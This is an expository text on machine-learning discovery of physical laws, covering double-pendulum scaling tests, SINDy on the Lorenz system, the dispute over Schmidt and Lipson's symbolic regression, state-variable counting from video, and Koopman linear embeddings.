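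On the other hand, the feature sets the network's weights, so changing it changes the forecast. A quantity decoded by a probe, by contrast, may be one the network doesn't use. But changing the feature may not affect the law as changing ρ does. In the true system, raising ρ by 1 adds x to y′ and does nothing else. Trede and colleagues found that in the model without the penalty, changing ρ altered many entries of the Jacobian, even though the model fitted its training range well. With the penalty, fewer entries changed. A model has learned the parameter in a useful sense if changing the feature has the same effect on the law as changing the parameter, including at values outside the training data, and a plot of the feature against ρ cannot establish this.

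### Changed masses, lengths and gravity

The double pendulum has five parameters: two masses, two lengths and gravity. Changing one of them may leave the motion essentially the same. Dividing the equations by suitable constants shows which changes matter. With μ = m₂/(m₁ + m₂) for the lower bob's share of the mass and κ = l₂/l₁ for the ratio of the lengths, the frictionless pendulum obeys

θ₁″ + μκ(θ₂″ cos D + θ₂′² sin D) + (g/l₁) sin θ₁ = 0

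κθ₂″ + θ₁″ cos D − θ₁′² sin D + (g/l₁) sin θ₂ = 0.

Only μ, κ and g/l₁ remain. Measuring time in units of √(l₁/g) removes g/l₁ as well, so the shape of the motion depends only on μ, κ and the starting state.

Changing gravity alone therefore changes only the speed of the motion. If gravity is c times as strong and the starting velocities are √c times as large, the pendulum passes through the same angles √c times as fast. A pendulum released from rest on the Moon, where gravity is about a sixth as strong as on Earth, follows the same path but takes about 2.5 times as long.

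| Change to the frictionless pendulum | Effect | New regime? |
|---|---|---|
| Both masses doubled | none | no |
| Gravity multiplied by 4 | motion twice as fast | no, if starting velocities double |
| Both lengths multiplied by 4 | motion half as fast | no, if starting velocities halve |
| Lower mass doubled | μ changes | yes |
| Lower rod doubled in length | κ changes | yes |

The condition on velocities matters because a test that halves gravity but keeps the energy the same changes the share of starting states that are chaotic, as well as the speed of the motion. With unit masses and lengths, a start at 60 joules under half the Earth's gravity is equivalent to one at 120 joules under full gravity. Cabrera and colleagues found that the chaotic share falls at such high energies.

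A network that takes gravity g as an input and was trained at several values of g should forecast correctly from a rescaled starting state at a new value. If it fails there but succeeds from the equivalent state at a familiar value, it has not learned a symmetry of the physical law. If a network was trained at one value and receives only the current state, failure shows only that it lacked information about g. The test is trivial if the designers have already converted the inputs to scaled time and velocities, because that builds in the symmetry.

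The symmetry can also be tested without a simulator. The network takes two steps at gravity g from angles θ and velocities v and, in a separate run, one step at 4g from the same angles and velocities 2v. Both runs should end at the same angles, with velocities twice as large in the second.

The harder test is to change μ or κ. Researchers could train a network on pendulums with μ between 0.4 and 0.6, then test it at 0.2 and 0.8, keeping the energy at the same multiple of the energy needed to stand both rods upright. As the lower mass approaches zero, so does μ, and the upper rod should swing like a single pendulum. A network that had learned how the masses enter the law would predict this even if all its training pendulums had heavy lower bobs.

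As of October 2026, there appear to be very few published tests of forecasting networks on double pendulums with unfamiliar parameters, and none that separates rescaled motion from new regimes. A score averaged over random changes in mass, length and gravity would mix the two and could make a network look better at extrapolating than it is.

Trede and colleagues' remedies might not transfer easily to this system. Gravity enters the accelerations linearly, as they assume, but without friction, changing gravity only rescales the motion. Changing the mass ratio does create new regimes, but solving the equations for θ₁″ puts 1 − μ cos² D in the denominator. Because μ and the angles appear there together, replacing μ with a function of μ can't make the dependence linear.

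Friction would make changing gravity a real test too. If the friction in the joints stays the same, a pendulum on the Moon loses more of its energy in each swing, because each swing takes longer. It would come to rest after fewer swings, so a network could no longer forecast its motion by slowing down that of a pendulum on Earth.

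## Accurate prediction and an understandable model

A physicist who has the double pendulum's equations can work out how it would swing on the Moon by changing the value of gravitational acceleration, but a network that forecasts the pendulum accurately on Earth may have no parameter for gravity. Predicting a system means giving its state at a later time. Simulating it means producing motion with the right invariant statistics, even if the path differs from the real system's. Understanding it means knowing which quantities matter and how they affect one another, well enough to work out what a change would do.

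None of these abilities guarantees the others. The three Lorenz equations are well understood and simulate the system correctly, but no one can use them to forecast far ahead. Panda makes good short forecasts but poor long rollouts, and a reader can't learn how the system works from its millions of weights. DynaBase is easy to follow, but it describes how to reuse a recording, not the system that produced it.

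According to *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data* (2023), a review of automated equation discovery, scientists have looked for simple laws to explain the world, anticipate its behavior and trust their interventions. An understandable model should therefore have few enough terms that a person can see what each one does. Its quantities should be ones that someone could define or measure without the model. It should also correctly predict the effects of changes, such as lowering ρ to 20 in the Lorenz system. This last requirement is the strictest, because a short formula with familiar symbols can still be wrong about cases outside the data.

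### SINDy on the Lorenz system

One way to get an understandable model is to write down many candidate terms and keep the few needed to fit the data. Brunton, Proctor and Kutz (2015), in *Discovering governing equations from data*, called their version sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics, or SINDy. They simulated the Lorenz system for 100 time units and recorded the state and its rates of change every 0.001 units, about 100,000 times.

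Their library contained every product of x, y and z up to the fifth order, from the constant 1 to z⁵, which makes 56 terms. Each of the three equations then has the form

z′ = ξ₁ + ξ₂x + ξ₃y + … + ξ₅₆z⁵.

Only 7 of the 168 coefficients should be nonzero. SINDy finds them by repeated fitting:

1. Choose all the coefficients to minimize the squared error in the rates of change.
2. Set every coefficient below a chosen cutoff to zero.
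3. Fit the remaining terms again.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the same terms survive each time.

Suppose the first fit gives z′ = 0.95xy − 2.6z + 0.03x² + 0.02y². A cutoff of 0.1 removes the terms in x² and y². The second fit then corrects the coefficients of xy and z, which were slightly off because the two extra terms had accounted for part of the motion.

Brunton and colleagues recovered exactly the right terms, with coefficients within 0.03% of the true values. With moderate noise, the first recovered equation was x′ = −9.9996x + 9.9998y, and the coefficient of x in the second was 27.998 instead of 28.

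This result isn't yet enough to answer every "what if" question, because the data came from a single setting and don't show that both coefficients in the first equation are the same parameter σ and have to change together. To learn how a parameter enters the equations, one can record data at several settings and add the parameter to the library. Brunton and colleagues did this for the logistic map, with ten values of μ between 2.5 and 3.95, some of which produce chaos. SINDy returned x(n + 1) = 0.9993μx − 0.9989μx², very close to the true μx − μx².

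### How the fit goes wrong

SINDy worked on the Lorenz system even with a lot of noise. When the noise became too strong, it picked the wrong terms before the coefficients became very inaccurate. But the noise was only in the rates of change, and independent errors largely average out over 100,000 samples. Most real recordings contain only states, so researchers have to calculate the rates from them. If each state has an error of about 0.01, subtracting two states 0.002 time units apart and dividing by the interval gives an error of about 7. Brunton and colleagues use a smoothing method to reduce such errors. Noise in the states also distorts the library of candidate terms, since a 1% error in z becomes an error of about 5% in z⁵.

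Which terms the cutoff deletes depends on the units. If someone recorded all three Lorenz variables in units 100 times smaller, the coefficients of xz and xy would fall from 1 to 0.01 in magnitude. A cutoff of 0.1 would then delete both products, and without them the equations are linear and can't produce chaos.

If the right term is missing from the library, the fit uses whatever resembles it. Without xy, for example, it could use the identity

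xy = ½x² + ½y² − ½(x − y)².

On the Lorenz attractor x and y are often close, so ½x² + ½y² is a fair substitute for xy much of the time, and an equation that used it would look reasonable but be wrong. A bigger library isn't always safer, though. Brunton and colleagues tested a non-chaotic linear system in which x and y spiral inwards at a rate of 0.1 while z decays at a rate of 0.3. SINDy recovered the system when the library went up to quadratic or cubic terms, but with fourth- or fifth-order terms the answer was no longer unique. A likely reason is that x² + y² decays at a rate of 0.2 and its square at 0.4, so a mixture of the two looks much like a decay at 0.3.

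The data can mislead the fit even when the library is complete. Brunton and colleagues applied SINDy to the flow behind a cylinder, where the vortices settle into a periodic, non-chaotic rhythm. A standard model of this flow describes two vortex patterns, x and y, and a change z in the average flow:

x′ = μx − ωy + Axz

z′ = −k(z − x² − y²),

with a matching equation for y. If k is large, z quickly approaches x² + y², and the first equation becomes

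x′ = μx − ωy + Ax(x² + y²).

Once the flow has settled, the quadratic and cubic versions fit equally well. SINDy returned cubic terms when the recordings covered only the settled flow, and the correct quadratic ones when they also covered the flow before it settled. The cubic version would forecast the settled flow accurately but mispredict what happens after a disturbance.

### Schmidt and Lipson's double pendulum

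Symbolic regression doesn't need a fixed list of terms. In its most common form, a program assembles random formulas from variables, numbers and operations, keeps those that fit the data best for their length, and combines and alters them over many generations. Other programs look for structure first. According to *Celestial Machine Learning* (2023), the program AI Feynman uses a neural network to test the unknown formula for symmetries and separable parts, then searches for each part separately.

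Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson made the evolutionary approach famous in *Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data* (2009), in which they searched for conserved quantities in motion-tracking data. A search that rewarded only constancy would soon return useless formulas such as sin²θ + cos²θ, which equals 1 whatever the pendulum does. They therefore scored each formula f by whether its derivatives predict how the variables change relative to each other. With two variables x and y, a constant f requires

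dx/dy = −(∂f/∂y)/(∂f/∂x),

which one can compare with the data. The useless formula fails because its derivatives are zero. For the double pendulum, the search found the energy, and Schmidt and Lipson wrote that it had done so without prior knowledge of physics.

Hillar and Sommer (2012), in *Comment on the article "Distilling free-form natural laws from experimental data"*, object that the published score for systems with more than two variables can't have produced this result. It uses

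δf/δy = ∂f/∂y + (∂f/∂x)(dx/dy) and δf/δx = ∂f/∂x + (∂f/∂y)(dy/dx)

and compares the ratio of the two with the measured dx/dy. But multiplying the second expression by dx/dy gives the first, so the ratio equals dx/dy for every f. By this score, every formula is a perfect law. Hillar and Sommer confirmed the problem on Schmidt and Lipson's own recordings of a simple oscillator, where the score didn't change from one candidate to another.

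They suspect that the search really used a condition like

y′(∂f/∂y) + y(∂f/∂x) = 0,

where x is a coordinate and y its velocity. This follows from Hamilton's equations in simple cases, so the score would already contain some of the physics. With the opposite sign, the condition can find a Lagrangian only if the kinetic energy is a plain sum of squared velocities. The double pendulum's kinetic energy also contains the product θ₁′θ₂′, which would explain why Schmidt and Lipson found its energy but not its Lagrangian.

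*Science*, which had published the original paper, rejected the comment. The comment's proof about the published score is short and correct, but its suggested replacement can't be the whole explanation. The two rods exchange energy, so the condition fails for each rod separately and holds only for the sum over both. It remains unclear how the search singled out the energy. The formula is easy to test on new recordings, so the criticism mainly affects the claim that the method used no physics.

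The choice of recordings also affects which conserved quantity a search finds. *Discovering Conservation Laws using Optimal Transport and Manifold Learning* (2022) identifies the separate energies of the double pendulum's two oscillations in data from its low-energy, non-chaotic motion. A search limited to such recordings could return either of these energies instead of the total.

### Counting state variables from video

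SINDy and symbolic regression both require someone to choose the variables first. In *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data* (2021), Chen, Huang and colleagues tried to find the variables from the data instead. Lipson was again a co-author. *Nature Computational Science* published the paper in 2022 under a different title.

Chen and colleagues first train a network to predict video frames through a compressed internal layer, then estimate the dimension of the set of activations in that layer. Such estimates usually rely on counting neighbors. Doubling the distance from a point takes in about 16 times as many neighbors in a four-dimensional set, but only 8 times as many in a three-dimensional one. A second network then compresses the layer to as many numbers as the estimated dimension, and they call these numbers neural state variables. They couldn't find the dimension by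 shrinking the first network's layer until its predictions failed, because very narrow networks are hard to train.

The method gave four variables for a rigid double pendulum, which is correct, and six for an elastic one. *Aligning AI-driven discovery with human intuition* (2024) later reported estimates for the rigid pendulum of 3.52 from this method and 4.02 from a new one. Such estimates depend on the recordings. A frictionless double pendulum filmed at a single energy would give at most three, because conservation of energy removes one dimension.

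Finding the number of variables is easier than identifying them. Any reversible conversion of the two angles and two velocities gives four equally valid variables, and the learned ones don't match the textbook ones. Without extra constraints, the learned variables also change abruptly during a single video, and *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024) describes their state space as highly disorganized. Both follow-up studies obtained smoother variables.

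Some jumps may be unavoidable if the rods turn all the way over. A single number that tracks an angle, with just one value for each position, must jump somewhere in a full circle, as from 360 degrees to 0. Floryan (2021), in *Data-driven discovery of intrinsic dynamics*, deals with this by covering the set of states with overlapping patches, each with its own coordinates. This keeps the number of variables at its minimum but makes the model harder to understand.

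### Linear coordinates for nonlinear systems

Chen's laboratory at Duke University has since looked for variables that make the equations simple. Moore, Mann and Chen (2024), in *Automated Global Analysis of Experimental Dynamics through Low-Dimensional Linear Embeddings*, use coordinates in which each coordinate's rate of change is a weighted sum of the coordinates. The journal *npj Complexity* published the work on December 17, 2025.

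A small example shows how extra coordinates can remove a nonlinearity. The system

x′ = −x and y′ = x² − y

contains a square. Adding a third coordinate s = x² gives

x′ = −x, y′ = s − y and s′ = −2s,

which is linear. Bernard Koopman showed in 1931 that linear coordinates exist for nonlinear systems in general, but there may have to be infinitely many of them.

Moore and colleagues train one network to convert the current state and a short stretch of its past into a list of coordinates ψ, and another to convert ψ back into the state. The coordinates follow ψ′ = Gψ for a fixed matrix G, so a forecast at any time takes one calculation, ψ(t) = e^(Gt)ψ(0). During training, they gradually give more weight to distant predictions, which reduced long-range errors nearly a hundredfold compared with a fixed training horizon. They then choose the smallest number of coordinates that doesn't noticeably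 increase the error.

| System | Long-run motion | State variables | Linear coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | rest | 2 | 3 |
| Van der Pol oscillator | cycle | 2 | 3 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley model of a nerve cell | cycle | 4 | 3 |
| Duffing oscillator | rest at one of two points | 2 | 6 |
| Magnetic pendulum (measured) | rest at one of several points | 2 | 6 |
| Lorenz-96 model of the atmosphere, weak forcing | cycle | 40 | 14 |

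Earlier linear models of the Duffing oscillator used between 21 and 1,000 coordinates. Moore and colleagues plot the prediction errors but do not give them as numbers.

None of the systems in the table is chaotic. For a measured double pendulum in chaotic motion, the error had little relation to the number of coordinates, so there was no clear number to choose. A separate experiment used 60 coordinates for the four state variables of a simulated double pendulum. The researchers also trained the method on the chaotic form of Lorenz-96, but only on forecasts of 0.8 time units, compared with 11 for the periodic form. ScienceBlog's *AI Cracks the Hidden Order Inside Chaotic Systems* reports the reduction from 40 variables to 14 without mentioning that it applies to the periodic form.

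Chaos is hard to capture in a compact linear model because nearby states in a linear system can keep separating exponentially only if some coordinate grows without limit, whereas chaotic motion stays bounded. Moore and colleagues penalize growing coordinates during training. If the penalty works, long forecasts can only settle down or oscillate steadily. Such a model may predict a double pendulum for a few seconds, but it can't have the right Lyapunov exponents.

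The linear coordinates make the non-chaotic systems easier to understand. One of the six Duffing coordinates hardly changes in time, and its value separates the two basins. But the encoding network has to determine the final resting point from the first few observations, so much of the difficulty is now in computing the coordinates rather than in the equations. Nobody has a formula for these coordinates, and changing the spring or magnet would require new ones.

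Moore and colleagues take their compact Hodgkin-Huxley result as evidence that the four original variables are redundant. However, they used only one set of parameters, and the motion settles into a cycle. Three coordinates may be enough only near that cycle, just as the cubic model of the cylinder flow was adequate only for settled flow.

### A formula for the network or for the data

Researchers can also apply symbolic regression to a trained network instead of to the recordings. *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues, 2022) did this with a network trained on 30 years of positions for the sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all. Their motion over that time is close to regular.

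One part of their network takes the displacement between two bodies and a learned number for each, and outputs a vector. The design applies this vector to one body and its negative to the other, which is Newton's third law. It then adds up the vectors acting on each body and divides by that body's learned number to get its acceleration, which is Newton's second law. The vectors therefore act as forces and the learned numbers as masses, but the network has to learn how force depends on mass and distance.

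Lemos and colleagues then gave 500 of the network's force vectors to PySR, a symbolic regression program, which returned Newton's law of gravitation. When they refitted the masses using this formula instead of the network, the results matched the true masses almost perfectly. Vafa and colleagues' orbital transformer, by contrast, had produced a different and wrong force law for each sample. It had no part reserved for forces between pairs of bodies, so there was nothing comparable to fit a formula to. Lemos and colleagues' success is good evidence that such a search works when the designers already know the general form of the law. They say that discovery is impossible without some assumptions.

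The formula predicted the orbits more accurately than the network did, so it can't be an exact description of the network, which would make the same errors. Lemos and colleagues attribute this to the search's bias toward simple formulas, which probably filtered out the network's small irregularities.

One can find out what a fitted formula describes by comparing it with both the network and the true system outside the training range. This comparison has five possible results.

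| Result outside the training range | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Formula, network and truth agree | The formula describes the law, and the network has learned it there too |
| Formula and truth agree, network differs | The formula describes the law, which the network only approximates within its range |
| Formula and network agree, truth differs | The formula describes the network, which has learned a wrong rule |
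| Network and truth agree, formula differs | The network has learned more than the formula expresses |
| All three differ | The formula is only a summary of the training range |

Lemos and colleagues expect the second result because they argue that the formula should hold at any scale, while the network is accurate only for inputs like those in training. The formula can also be checked against the network inside the training range. If it describes the network, it should reproduce the network's errors, predicting too high or too low in the same places.

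### Named states in a chaotic model

A model can also be hard to follow even when all its parts have a physical meaning. Munigety (2026), in *Between Amnesia and Chaos*, trained networks of 20 simulated masses joined by springs to remember a signal. Each internal number is the position or velocity of a mass, so researchers can plot the motion and monitor its energy. He argues that this makes the model easier to inspect than a matrix of weights, but that the path from a given input to its output is "no more legible than for any chaotic system".

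His measurements support the argument for part of the damping range. The largest Lyapunov exponent was 0.23 at very low damping and fell below zero when the damping exceeded 0.121. The trained networks settled at average damping between 0.07 and 0.23, so chaos can't account for any difficulty in understanding those above 0.121. With 20 coupled masses, an output may be hard to explain even without chaos.

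Even in the chaotic networks, one can trace each force over a short step. But chaos prevents a short explanation of a much later state, because that state depends on tiny details of the initial conditions. The Lorenz equations have the same limitation. They explain why the air circulates and why the motion settles at ρ = 20, but they give no short explanation of why a trajectory is on the left wing at time 40.

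### Systems without a short description

All these methods assume that a short description exists, but some systems may not have one. *From reductionism to realism* (2025) observes that successful models in mathematical biology often stand alone, each limited to a particular system or process, and attributes this to the nature of biological systems. This is a reason to doubt that the methods of physics will work everywhere, though it is a weaker claim than saying that no short description exists.

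About 10³⁰⁸ different rules turn ten yes-or-no inputs into one yes-or-no output, but there are only about 10²⁶ strings of 20 symbols from an alphabet of 20, so almost none of the rules can have a formula that short. This doesn't settle whether real systems have short formulas, since the rules in nature may tend to be simple, as the success of physics suggests.

A failed search is also weak evidence that no short law exists, because length depends on the permitted vocabulary. For the equal double pendulum, solving for the upper rod's acceleration gives

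θ₁″ = −[θ₁′² sin D cos D + θ₂′² sin D + 2(g/l) sin θ₁ − (g/l) sin θ₂ cos D]/(2 − cos² D).

A SINDy library of products of sines, cosines and velocities has no way to express the division. It can only approximate it with the series

1/(2 − cos² D) = ½(1 + ½cos² D + ¼cos⁴ D + …),

which takes seven terms to get within 1% when the rods are parallel. Multiplied by the four terms in the brackets, that makes 28 terms, and someone who saw them might conclude that the pendulum has no simple law. But if the library also includes the other rod's acceleration times cos D, the same law has three terms:

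θ₁″ = −½θ₂″ cos D − ½θ₂′² sin D − (g/l) sin θ₁.
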